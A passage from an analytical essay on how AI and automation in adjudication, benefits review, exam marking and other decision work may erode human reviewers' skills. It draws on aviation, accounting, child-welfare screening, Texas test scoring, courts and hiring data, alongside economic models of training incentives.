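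The comparison is least reassuring on detecting mistakes. An aircraft that strays from its assigned altitude sets off an alert and leaves a record, and investigators examine crashes in detail. The FAA issued its 2013 alert because flight data showed an increase in handling errors. When Keogh wrongly upholds a refusal, his agency records only that he completed a review.

Aviation also gives newcomers a better start than Keogh had, since Keogh started with the automation. All 16 of Casner's pilots had trained extensively in flying on basic instruments, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand control may not hold if future pilots get less of that training. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots learning its new A350 would spend the first simulator session flying by hand, before learning to use the automation.

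### Flying became safer anyway

The FAA, its auditors and EASA all credit automation with making flying safer, in the same documents where they express concern about pilots' manual skills. Better training and aircraft design also helped, but aviation's safety record still contradicts any simple claim that people are worse off once machines take over routine work and human skill declines.

The same could happen with benefits. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 400 people, half of them ask for a review, and skilled reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. That leaves 240 people wrongly refused. If a machine wrongly refuses only 100 people, half of them ask for a review, and weaker reviewers correct 40% of the errors they see, 80 people are still wrongly refused. Far fewer people end up with a wrong decision, but someone like Pruett who contests one has half the chance of getting it corrected.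 The case for skilled reviewers therefore has to give some weight to what happens to the people the machine wrongly refuses, as well as to the total number of errors.

Aviation's safety record also doesn't show that skilled humans have become unnecessary. Airlines achieved it with pilots on board, many of whom had learned on less automated aircraft, and nobody has comparable evidence from a generation that never flew by hand. Airlines also have strong reasons to keep their automation reliable, since crashes kill customers and crew and are widely reported, whereas a benefits agency saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim.

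## What is known about judges, caseworkers and other adjudicators?

Researchers have tested pilots and endoscopists with the automation off, but nobody appears to have done the same with people who decide cases. No published study seems to have measured how well judges or benefits officials decide without AI, both before it entered their work and some years later.

The gap may exist partly because judges have not relied much on AI. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on the risk scores that courts use in bail, sentencing and parole, and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges who decide much as before are still getting practice, so there may be little skill loss to find yet. Dyevre also reports that much is still unknown about how judges respond to AI advice.

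The closest experiment is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which simulated a court's review of default judgments. A court can enter these against people who never respond to a lawsuit, but somebody has to check that the paperwork is in order. People who used an AI assistant were more accurate than people who worked alone, because they generally accepted its correct recommendations, including in cases that unassisted reviewers got wrong. The study compared the two at a single point in time, so it can't show how using the assistant affects reviewers' own ability over time. The paper also notes that once a court has put its knowledge into software, changing that knowledge takes more work and skill. This court was still revising its review criteria, so someone who understands default judgments has to work out what each revision means for the software.

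The remaining evidence is indirect, and some of it is a long way from a benefits office.

| Evidence | How close the work is to Keogh's | What it shows about unaided skill |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants who lost their software | Close: applying tax rules to clients' records | Their own accounts of what they could no longer do |
| Child welfare call screeners | Close: deciding about families from calls and records | Often sound decisions despite wrong scores |
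| Texas exam markers | Fairly close: a machine marks first and a human can re-mark | Very little |
| US trial judges and lawyers | Close, but no machine took the work | Complaints about lost experience |
| Tennis umpires | Distant: split-second calls | One game at Wimbledon |
| AI tools for arbitrators and judges | Very close | Nothing yet |

### Accountants after seven years of automation

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants track the value of clients' buildings, vehicles and machines as they age. This is harder than it sounds because the loss of value a company reports in its accounts can differ from the loss it reports for tax. The differences add up over the years, and if nobody records them, the resulting mismatch is very hard to trace.

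From 2008, a program did nearly all of this work. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose a method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax form. The accountants were still legally responsible for checking the reports, but came to submit them without examining them further. When the tax agency had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the program suggested. The accountants were qualified, but their review was nominal. It did no visible harm for seven years because the program got everything right.

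To simplify the firm's software, its managers replaced the program in 2015 with a general system that lacked these functions. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of figures, and one accountant said they hadn't known that the program recorded them or that it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker.

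The interviews suggest both kinds of deskilling. One accountant had long experience of the work before she relied on the program, and afterwards felt unsure how to do it. Two others had joined around the time the program arrived. They knew the standard cases but had little reason to learn the finer points, so they had probably never learned some of what they lacked.

Nobody tested these accountants before the firm began using the program or after it stopped. The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, held after the firm had decided to drop the program. People struggling with a new system may blame their memory for problems partly caused by worse tools. The researchers were studying automation more generally when three accountants mentioned the problem, and they pursued it because it had already happened. Their study shows how such a loss can happen in office work, but not how often.

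Two popular safeguards also seem to have done little at the firm. The program could explain its calculations, in keeping with the aims of the EU's AI Act, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The firm also appointed one person to attend the maker's training and pass it on to colleagues. One colleague recalled tuning out because the program had already done the thinking. The appointed expert left soon after the firm dropped the program.

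The accountants rebuilt their skills by working through old files, studying the tax rules and attending training that the firm now made compulsory, and by mid-2017 they were clearly improving. But they had to do the work themselves again, and the tax agency had told them that something was wrong. Keogh's agency, by contrast, still has its system, and nobody writes in to point out errors in the refusals he upheld.

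### Child welfare screeners and the wrong scores

A fault in another program gave researchers a rare chance to see whether experienced staff catch a machine's errors. Screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, screeners could not decline to investigate without a supervisor's approval. Because of the fault, the tool received some facts about families as zeros, so screeners sometimes saw wrong scores.

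In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the study Green cited as an exception, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the one shown, and around 30% otherwise. Caution alone does not explain the difference, because investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in that band whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited. Screeners also sent the highest-risk cases for investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

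Screeners corrected scores less often when they were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault. Some of the visits to wrongly flagged families may have been justified, since a lower score does not mean no risk. But a wrongly flagged family is in much the same position as Pruett. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland that found a different pattern. When human error made a recommendation wrong, judges tended to discount it if it was too harsh, but were more likely to follow it if it was too lenient for a violent offence.

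The screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They would have produced the same figures if they had judged each case on the call and the records and given the score only some weight. That would be good enough for a claimant, because the right decision matters more to them than whether the reviewer spotted the software's error.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think experience probably helped the screeners avoid following the tool's errors, since they had learned to decide cases before it existed and knew how to read the raw records. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The study did not compare experienced screeners with new ones, so it shows that experienced people like Brandt can often avoid following a machine's errors, but not that new people like Keogh can't. The county must by now have staff who have never worked without the tool, and comparing them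 with the longer-serving screeners would help answer this.

Access to evidence also matters. The screeners heard from the caller and could look up the correct facts in the county's database. They also decided every case the study counted, including the ordinary ones, with the score as advice. Their experience is therefore encouraging for AI that advises people, but much less encouraging for a system that decides first and has people handle only the complaints.

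### Texas exam marking and the human rescore

Since December 2023, a scoring engine has first marked most written answers on STAAR, Texas's school tests, though families can still get a human to look again. The state developed the engine from a sample of 3,000 answers that people had already marked. STAAR results can affect whether teenagers graduate and whether the state takes over a school district.

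The number of human markers fell sharply, though the reported totals differ. The Texas Tribune (2024) quoted a state education agency official as saying that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle later reported, citing the same agency, that it hired almost 10,000 fewer markers than the year before, when it hired about 15,000. The two accounts may count different things, but both imply a cut of about two-thirds. The starting point was unusually high because a 2023 redesign had given the tests six to seven times as many written answers, so the engine partly replaced markers whom Texas had only just begun to need.

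People still mark many answers. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least a quarter of the answers go to a human as well as the scoring engine, as do those that the engine flags as unusual or borderline. If the human's score differs, it replaces the engine's. People also mark every answer on the Spanish-language tests. The state chooses some of the answers for human marking at random to check the engine, and this also keeps markers in practice on ordinary answers as well as unusual ones.

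A family or school district that doubts a score can ask for a human to mark the answer again. The fee is $50, and officials told the San Antonio Report that it had been in place for years before the scoring engine. *Reporting Events*, the Texas Education Agency's guidance for districts, says the district pays only if the score does not improve. In July 2025, The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that the Dallas district had submitted 5,420 tests and 35% had received higher scores. The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 had. Statewide, scores had risen so far on 28% of about 21,600 reading tests, out of more than 3 million taken. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing their English test to passing it.

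These figures are weaker evidence against the engine than they seem, because districts choose the answers that look under-marked and the rules do not allow a score to fall. Suppose two equally good markers disagree on 40% of essays, and the second is as likely to be more generous as less. A fifth of rescored essays would then go up and none would go down, even if every first mark was as sound as the second. A Texas court made a similar point in 2025 when it ruled against districts that had challenged the engine. It said a rescore can show that the machine and a human disagreed, but not which was right. According to the state, humans had originally marked some of the answers sent for rescoring.

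The Dallas school district sent in roughly 450 third-grade tests for human re-marking. Scores rose on 85% of them, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Careful markers would not usually disagree by that much, so something probably went wrong with those tests. Human re-marking revealed the problem, but the figures don't show whether the scoring engine caused it.

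None of this measures whether the remaining markers have become worse. Before they can mark a question, they study sample answers with agreed scores, practise, and pass a qualifying test, so Texas can train a new group of temporary markers when it needs one. If that test is sound, the argument that reviewers must learn from years of routine cases does not apply to these markers. It applies better to the teachers who choose the sample answers and agree on their scores. These teachers learned to judge writing by reading children's essays in class, but The Austin Chronicle quotes an English teacher who thinks she used AI to give feedback on at least one practice essay.

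Texas has since made human review easier to get. Since December 2025, it has re-marked essays on its reading and writing tests whenever a student is within one point of the next performance level, without the student having to ask or pay (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This partly addresses Green's complaint that review on request burdens the people a decision has harmed. A 2025 law will require such re-marking by hand from the 2027–28 school year, when it also replaces STAAR with a new set of tests (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). Schools will have to receive results within two business days of the end of testing (Texas Education Agency, *Overview of House Bill 8*, 2025), but students will take the writing section separately in April, which leaves more time for human marking.

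Errors also occur in answers that the engine did not mark. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that experts had re-marked some short typed answers of this kind by hand as part of an annual review, and that the changes raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts.

### How trials became rare without AI

American courts lost much of their practice in holding trials long before AI could have been the cause. The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that 11.5% of federal civil cases that ended in 1962 had gone to trial, compared with only 1.8% in 2002. The number of trials fell from about 5,800 to about 4,600, even though the courts were disposing of five times as many cases. The share has since dropped below 1%. Instead, parties settle or a judge decides the case on written motions.

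Judges and senior lawyers have complained for decades that younger litigators rarely question a witness before a jury, and that some reach the top of their firms having hardly tried a case. Some federal judges now encourage firms to let junior lawyers argue motions in court, which implies that they think courtroom experience matters and is scarce. But these are impressions, and older professionals often think that younger ones are less well trained. No one gave trial lawyers the same test in 1962 and 2002, so their skills can't be compared directly. Younger litigators have also had more practice at writing motions and negotiating settlements, which is most of what their clients now need.

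The decline in trials resembles the argument's last step, in which a right remains in law but loses its substance. The US Constitution still guarantees a jury trial in many federal civil cases. But lost skill is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because trials are slow, expensive and risky, so most people would settle even with a superb trial lawyer. The history also shows that a profession can lose most of its practice at a task over forty years while its members keep the same qualifications. AI could speed up such a process, but stopping the use of AI would not necessarily reverse it.

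### Wimbledon after the line judges

Tennis is a clearer case of machines replacing people, though the work is very different. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its roughly 300 line judges, who had called balls in or out, with a camera system. A chair umpire still runs each match and is supposed to call the lines if the system fails.

The line-calling system failed on Centre Court that July, during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Somebody had switched off part of it by mistake, and it missed three calls in one game. According to the All England Club, which runs the tournament, the chair umpire made two of the calls himself, although nobody had told him the system was off. On the third, he stopped play and had the point replayed, though television pictures showed the ball was out. Pavlyuchenkova would have won the game if the ball had been called out, but she lost it. She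 went on to win the match.

It would be a stretch to call this deskilling, because the umpire had trained when line judges were still used and caught two of the three errors without warning. The larger problem was that he did not know he was supposed to be making the calls. The club responded by removing the option to switch off the tracking manually, which makes this failure less likely but does not improve an umpire's ability to judge line calls.

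Future umpires may be affected differently, because chair umpires have traditionally started out as line judges, watching thousands of balls at close range before taking charge of a match. Wimbledon kept some former line judges as assistants to the umpire, but they don't call the lines. Smaller tournaments without the cameras can still train newcomers, and the French Open was still using line judges in 2025. These opportunities to practice will become rarer as the cameras get cheaper. Whether this matters depends on how often the cameras fail. Officials can replay a point after a failure, but an agency can't undo the months Pruett spent without her benefit.

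### Which cases the new tools take

Some organisations now use AI for parts of adjudication itself. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. AAA-ICDR (2025) describes it as trained on the association's past construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled. It handles construction disputes between two parties who have agreed to use it and to have the case decided on documents, without a hearing. The parties check the system's summary of their arguments, and a human arbitrator then reviews the result, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

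According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the system had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and time savings of at least 20–25% over ordinary documents-only arbitration. If the savings come from the human arbitrator working fewer hours, each case will involve less human judgment than before, but the association has not published those hours.

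Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, describe these routine cases as small disputes that a single arbitrator usually decides for a fixed fee. A small case without witnesses sounds like a sensible first appointment for a new arbitrator, but there seems to be no published account of whether beginners started on such cases. Many arbitrators come to the job after a career in law or construction, so they may have developed most of their judgment before their first appointment. The AAA-ICDR also plans to extend its AI arbitrator to other industries and larger claims, well beyond the cases that a beginner might get.

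Drafting tools for judges come closer to work that beginners are known to do. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a tool that uses several companies' language models to research law, summarise motions and draft orders. Six judges and their research attorneys are trying it, mainly in civil cases, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. One use is helping to draft tentative rulings, which set out how a judge is inclined to decide a motion. The court's chief administrator said judges use the tool this way, but a spokesperson said the tests involve only motions the court has already decided. The contract allows tests on live cases. In Riverside County, seven court attorneys use the tool mostly for research memos, not tentative rulings.

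One Los Angeles judge worries that colleagues will "get stuck to that initial analysis", which would be automation bias in people who already know how to judge. The tool could affect their assistants more slowly and less visibly. The court evaluates it against the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, and so assesses it as a substitute for their work. Riverside officials suggested starting with the motions that staff find most laborious, such as disputes over lawyers' fees and over which evidence each side must hand over. But someone who works through a few hundred of these motions learns what a reasonable fee looks like and how to tell when a lawyer is stalling.

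Not all of this work trains future judges. Some research attorneys make a career of the job and already know it well, so the risk for them is that their skills decay. Law clerks are more often recent graduates, and some later become judges. The tool's founder argues that courts could not hire enough people to keep up with their growing workload. That is a fair point for a court with a long backlog, where the tool may take over work that nobody would have done properly and so take away less practice than it seems to.

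Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, is wary of AI in criminal cases and told CalMatters that it would be better suited to low-level, repetitive and routine tasks. That is the cautious choice for the defendant in front of the court, but it would give AI the tasks that a clerk who hopes to become a judge would learn on.

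## Why might the reviewer pool shrink even when each organisation acts sensibly?

A court with a long backlog has good reasons to let AI draft its rulings, as does a benefits agency to let AI decide its easy claims. Neither wants the country to run short of people who can judge such cases, but their choices could cause a shortage, because good AI makes skilled staff less valuable to their employer, and an employer that stops training beginners can hope to hire people trained elsewhere.

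### A stock that practice refills

Training and practice add to the reviewer pool, while retirement and skill decay reduce it. In an economic model in their paper on testing reviewers, Gan and Gan write this as *K*′ = *qK* + *u*, where *K* is the skill available now, *K*′ is the skill available in the next period, *q* is the share of current skill that survives until then, and *u* is what new practice and training add. If *u* stays the same, the pool settles at *u*/(1 − *q*), where additions just replace losses.

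The hypothetical country with 900 reviewers, 30 of whom retire each year, stays at 900 if it trains 30 newcomers a year. If it trains only 15, it loses 15 reviewers a year and has 450 after thirty years. That is still well above the 200 its contested cases require, so a pool can remain large enough despite a large cut in training. But if those 450 have also stopped deciding ordinary claims, each may be less competent than today's reviewers, which a headcount would not show.

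Staff used to learn to review cases by deciding them, which added little cost because the agency needed those decisions anyway. Once AI makes the decisions, giving staff practice becomes a separate expense that a manager has to justify.

### Why a better checker leaves less skill behind

Gan and Gan's model describes an organisation that must catch a certain kind of error. It has an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Its evidence comes from signs that anyone would notice, signs that take skill to notice, and whatever the checker flags. These add up in a simple way if we use d′, the measure of how well someone can tell errors from everything else:

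d′² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

The 0.25 stands for what an untrained person can see, and *K* stands for skill. *G* stands for the checker and drops to zero when the checker fails. If staff are allowed to raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases, they catch a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a proportion.

Suppose the staff have little skill (*K* = 0.48). With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), they catch 53% of errors, and one more unit of skill would raise that to 64%. With a strong checker (*G* = 16), they catch 99.3%, and the same unit would raise that only to 99.5%. The extra skill prevents about fifty times as many missed errors with the weak checker as with the strong one.

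If the strong checker failed, that extra unit would raise detection from 21.5% to 37%. But the organisation has to pay for skill all the time and needs it mainly during failures, so it keeps less. Practice disappears before training does, because working by hand gives up the AI's speed, while a little training costs little.

Gan and Gan worked out the cheapest policy for three organisations that differ only in their checkers. They then had each checker fail after working well for a long time.

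| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

An untrained person would catch 12.6%, so when the best checker fails, the people backing it up are not much better than novices. They recover quickly because, in the model, everyone knows of the failure at once and retraining starts immediately.

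These figures all come from a model whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. In the model, the organisation with the best checker is acting sensibly, because over a long run of good and bad periods it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, and its total costs are lower. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other misses 23.0%.

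### When the result weakens or reverses

The size of these gaps depends on the settings, in which skill fades by 15% per period and the checker is down a fifth of the time, usually for long stretches. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error it misses. If skill faded more slowly, the same amount of training would maintain more of it.

The direction of the result depends on whether a better checker reduces the number of extra errors that a more skilled reviewer catches. A tool that helps experts more than novices might not do this. For example, software that set the pharmacy record beside the dates of missed appointments might help Brandt a great deal and Keogh hardly at all. An agency with such software would have more reason to employ people like Brandt.

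The condition can also fail if the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates false alarms on fewer than about 2.3% of sound cases. Staff then need so much evidence to flag a case that neither skill nor the checker helps much alone, and improving one makes the other more useful. This might happen at an agency that let its reviewers overturn almost no sound refusals. But once untrained staff can catch half the errors with the checker, the organisation again keeps less skill as the checker improves further.

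An organisation can also make up for missing skill by accepting more false alarms. If, when the best checker failed, the staff behind it accepted false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. For a benefits agency, that would mean allowing more doubtful claims on review, including some from people who do not qualify.

### Why retraining can come too late

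The figures in the table assume that training works by the next period, but Brandt learned from several thousand claims. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods before new training takes effect. If it starts with 1, its skill falls to 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two, and 0.729 after three. To still have 1 after three periods, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, it must start with the required level divided by *q*^(*L*−1), where *q* is the share of skill it keeps each period and *L* is the number of periods before training takes effect.

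At those rates, a country that needs 200 competent reviewers would need about 275 when the failure began. If training took eight periods to take effect, it would need about 420. It could manage with fewer if some trainees were already in training, or if reviewers kept up their skill by returning to manual work during the failure. But manual work may restore skill slowly. The accountants who lost their software in 2015 did not clearly improve until mid-2017.

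### Hiring people whom someone else trained

Gan and Gan's model covers a single organisation, while Lovett considers many employers that draw on the same experts. An employer that stops hiring beginners keeps all the money it saves on their pay and supervision, while the whole profession shares the eventual shortage. When it needs an expert, it can hire one whom another employer trained five to twenty years ago. One employer's choice makes almost no difference to the total supply of experts, but if they all reason this way, nobody trains the next generation. Lovett compares this to Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding animals.

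The economist Gary Becker described part of this problem in 1964, when he argued that employers underinvest in skills that workers can take to a competitor. Lovett argues that professions kept producing experts anyway because employers needed beginners to do the junior work, and the beginners learned from doing it. Lovett calls that need the "hidden governance mechanism". Nobody designed it, so no one is responsible for replacing it when AI does the junior work instead.

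Lovett expects an occupation to be most vulnerable if AI can do its beginners' tasks and its work divides easily into separate pieces. The risk is also higher if regulators don't demand human expertise, mistakes don't cause visible disasters, or no strong professional body can enforce standards. Benefits work looks vulnerable on most of these counts. Its reviewers usually need no licence, and hardly anyone but the person refused notices a wrong refusal.

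The central argument fits benefits work less well, because employers can rely on each other's training only if they compete for the same experts. A national benefits agency may be the only employer in the country that decides disability claims, so it can't hire someone like Brandt from a rival, and the people it trains have few other places to use what they know. On Becker's reasoning, such an agency should be fairly willing to pay for training, while lenders and insurers, which can hire each other's staff, have less reason to.

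A public agency has a similar problem over time. A manager who stops recruiting saves money in this year's budget, but the shortage of reviewers appears ten or twenty years later, under a successor.

So far this is only a prediction, and Lovett says that most professions show no measurable disruption to their usual hiring. Lovett also accepts a reply to Hardin from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities often protect what they share by agreeing on rules and monitoring whether people follow them.

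### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

If Lovett is right, an early sign should be a fall in junior hiring for work that AI does well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence. It uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month to compare November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

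The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an assistant. Both findings fit Lovett's account.

It is much less certain that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. In one analysis, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for interest rates, remote work and the share of workers with degrees, the difference shrank to 8 points and could have been due to chance. Most of that reduction came from adjusting for education. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI affects jobs, if AI is especially good at what people learn in college.

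The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Many benefits officials work in public administration, so the payroll figures are a particularly poor guide to their employment.

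Interest rates are the main rival explanation. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. Once interest rates were accounted for, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT.

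But unemployment records miss many people who never got a first job, and the data on when graduates started work end in December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Interest rates may well have started the decline in junior hiring, but they don't easily explain why it continued.

Other studies have found mixed results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Johnston and Makridis, which found that employment in AI-exposed sectors rose through 2024. It also describes one by Tucker, which found that early-career hiring fell, though some of the trends may predate ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior jobs, and Danish and American studies that found no discernible effect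 on overall employment.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports no significant difference in payroll between industries more and less exposed to AI through early 2026, and predicts that any effect would appear first in the hiring of newcomers. A fall in junior hiring could easily leave the payroll totals unchanged, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American payroll sample. But the totals would also be unchanged if AI had no effect.

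Employers' plans are mixed too. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) compiles figures showing that entry-level postings on the job site Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. Yet in a spring survey, employers planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before.

IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, according to IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, gave a reason much like Lovett's, warning that without entry-level hires "the well simply dries up" in three to five years. LaMoreaux predicts in Fortune (2026) that the companies that invest heavily in beginners now will be the most successful by then. If so, training benefits the employer that provides it, and Lovett's problem is smaller than it looks. IBM sells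 AI and was announcing a plan, so this is weak evidence of what other employers will do. But the plan makes sense for a large company that expects to keep many of the people it trains.

The work recruits do matters as much as how many there are. IBM describes entry-level work as shifting from repetitive tasks to jobs such as checking AI output for quality and bias, which is close to what Keogh does. Catrinescu models a firm in which AI first reduces the need for juniors and later lets them take over work that used to require seniors. Juniors rise from 58% to 66% of the staff by 2035. But the firm has too few seniors from 2032, because people in the model become senior only by practising unaided on work that AI can't do, and the amount of that work is shrinking.

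Those dates depend on assumed numbers, including the speed at which AI takes over expert work, for which Catrinescu has no measured rate. The model also assumes that people learn only from unaided work, but in the programming trials, people who asked AI for explanations learned well. Still, the model shows how a profession could hire plenty of beginners and run short of experts, with no sign of the shortage in employment figures until it arrived.

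### Who pays for a poor review

The organisation in Gan and Gan's main example pays for every error it misses, but a benefits agency does not. If Keogh wrongly upholds a refusal, Pruett loses the income, and the agency saves both her benefit and the money it would have spent on training Keogh. The agency bears some of the cost only if she takes the case further or a newspaper reports it.

Gan and Gan also calculate that, with the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. If each failure is independent of the last, an organisation that bears less than about 6% of the harm never pays for skill. This cut-off falls to about 3% if failures tend to persist, because skill is then useful for longer.

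For wrong refusals, a benefits agency's share could even be negative, since it saves money on each one, while it loses money on wrong grants. An agency that looked only at its budget would therefore keep people who are good at spotting claims it should have refused, and would have little reason to keep people like Brandt, who spot refusals it should not have made. Few agencies would go that far, because they answer to courts and ministers and many of their officials want to get decisions right. But they still have a financial incentive to favour the first kind of reviewer, and Pruett can't take her claim to a different agency.

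Other organisations may also depend on the agency's training. A tribunal that hears further appeals, or a charity that advises claimants, might hire former officials like Brandt. If the agency stops training such officials, the tribunal and the charity lose a source of expertise, but the agency has no financial reason to consider that loss. Lovett's argument can therefore apply even where one agency decides every claim.

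The checker in Gan and Gan's model fails visibly, but in Pruett's case the system is running normally and has got her claim wrong. Keogh can't use its answer to find the error, because that answer is itself wrong. Much like staff whose checker has failed, he has little but his own skill to rely on. But since nobody knows that anything has failed, the retraining that helps the organisation recover in the model would never start.

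Another difference is that skilled staff in the model catch errors all the time, while Keogh's agency uses them only for contested refusals. A better machine still lowers the return on their skill at the agency, because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct. In the earlier example, a machine cut wrong refusals from 400 to 100. Training that raised reviewers' correction rate from 40% to 80% would have corrected 80 more wrong refusals before the machine, but only 20 more after it. Many people who contest a refusal were rightly refused, so the number of reviews, and of reviewers to train, may fall much less than the number of wrong refusals.

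An agency could sensibly conclude that the training is no longer worth its cost. A minimum-skill rule could prevent that. Gan and Gan consider one that requires an organisation to always have enough skill to catch at least half of errors without its checker. If the organisation bears the full harm of its errors, the rule raises its costs by about 15% with the best checker but adds nothing with the two weaker ones, because with those it would keep enough skill anyway. If it bears only 30% of the harm, the rule raises its costs with all three checkers. Organisations whose mistakes mainly hurt other people therefore have the most reason to resist such a rule.

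## If the machine decides better, does the reviewer's skill still matter?

An agency that pays to keep its reviewers skilled wastes the money if they do not improve on the machine's decisions. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than people do, a reviewer like Keogh, who upholds nearly everything, does little harm because most of the decisions he upholds are right. A confident reviewer may do more harm by overturning sound decisions along with the wrong ones.

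As the system improves, a reviewer of the same skill can go from doing more good than harm to doing more harm than good. In the earlier example, the benefits agency's system had wrongly refused 240 of the 600 people who asked for a review and rightly refused the other 360. If Brandt handles all the reviews and corrects 80% of the errors, she puts 192 cases right. She does more good than harm unless she overturns more than 192 of the 360 correct refusals, or 53%. If a better system had wrongly refused only 50 of the people who asked, and rightly refused the same 360, Brandt would correct 40 errors and do net harm if she overturned more than 11% of the correct refusals. At 15%, she would make 54 new mistakes while correcting 40.

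These limits treat a wrong grant and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Many people would disagree, since a wrong refusal takes a sick person's income while taxpayers share the cost of a wrong grant. If a wrong refusal counts as three times as bad, Brandt's limit with the better system rises from 11% to 33%. But whatever the weights, a better machine leaves less room for a reviewer's own mistakes, so an agency with an excellent machine is better off without reviewers unless they are very good.

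### Judging the machine by its results

Some research suggests that reviewers often fail this test. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that human involvement increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is puzzled that laws insist on a human most strongly where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport.

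Aziz Huq makes the most developed legal argument on this question in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argues that where governments make decisions in large numbers and have plenty of past data, as in welfare, machines usually make fewer errors than people, and human review tends to add errors overall. When probation officers overrode risk scores, for example, their predictions became less accurate. Huq also treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places.

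Huq also considers Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, whose case is much like Pruett's. She was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she got help only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that under a right of review, people with bad claims would appeal too, reviewers would struggle to tell them apart from people like Taylor, and the decision to appeal might depend more on money and education than on merit. Huq doubts that it would help much to limit appeals to people just below the threshold, an approach similar to Texas's automatic re-marking of essays.

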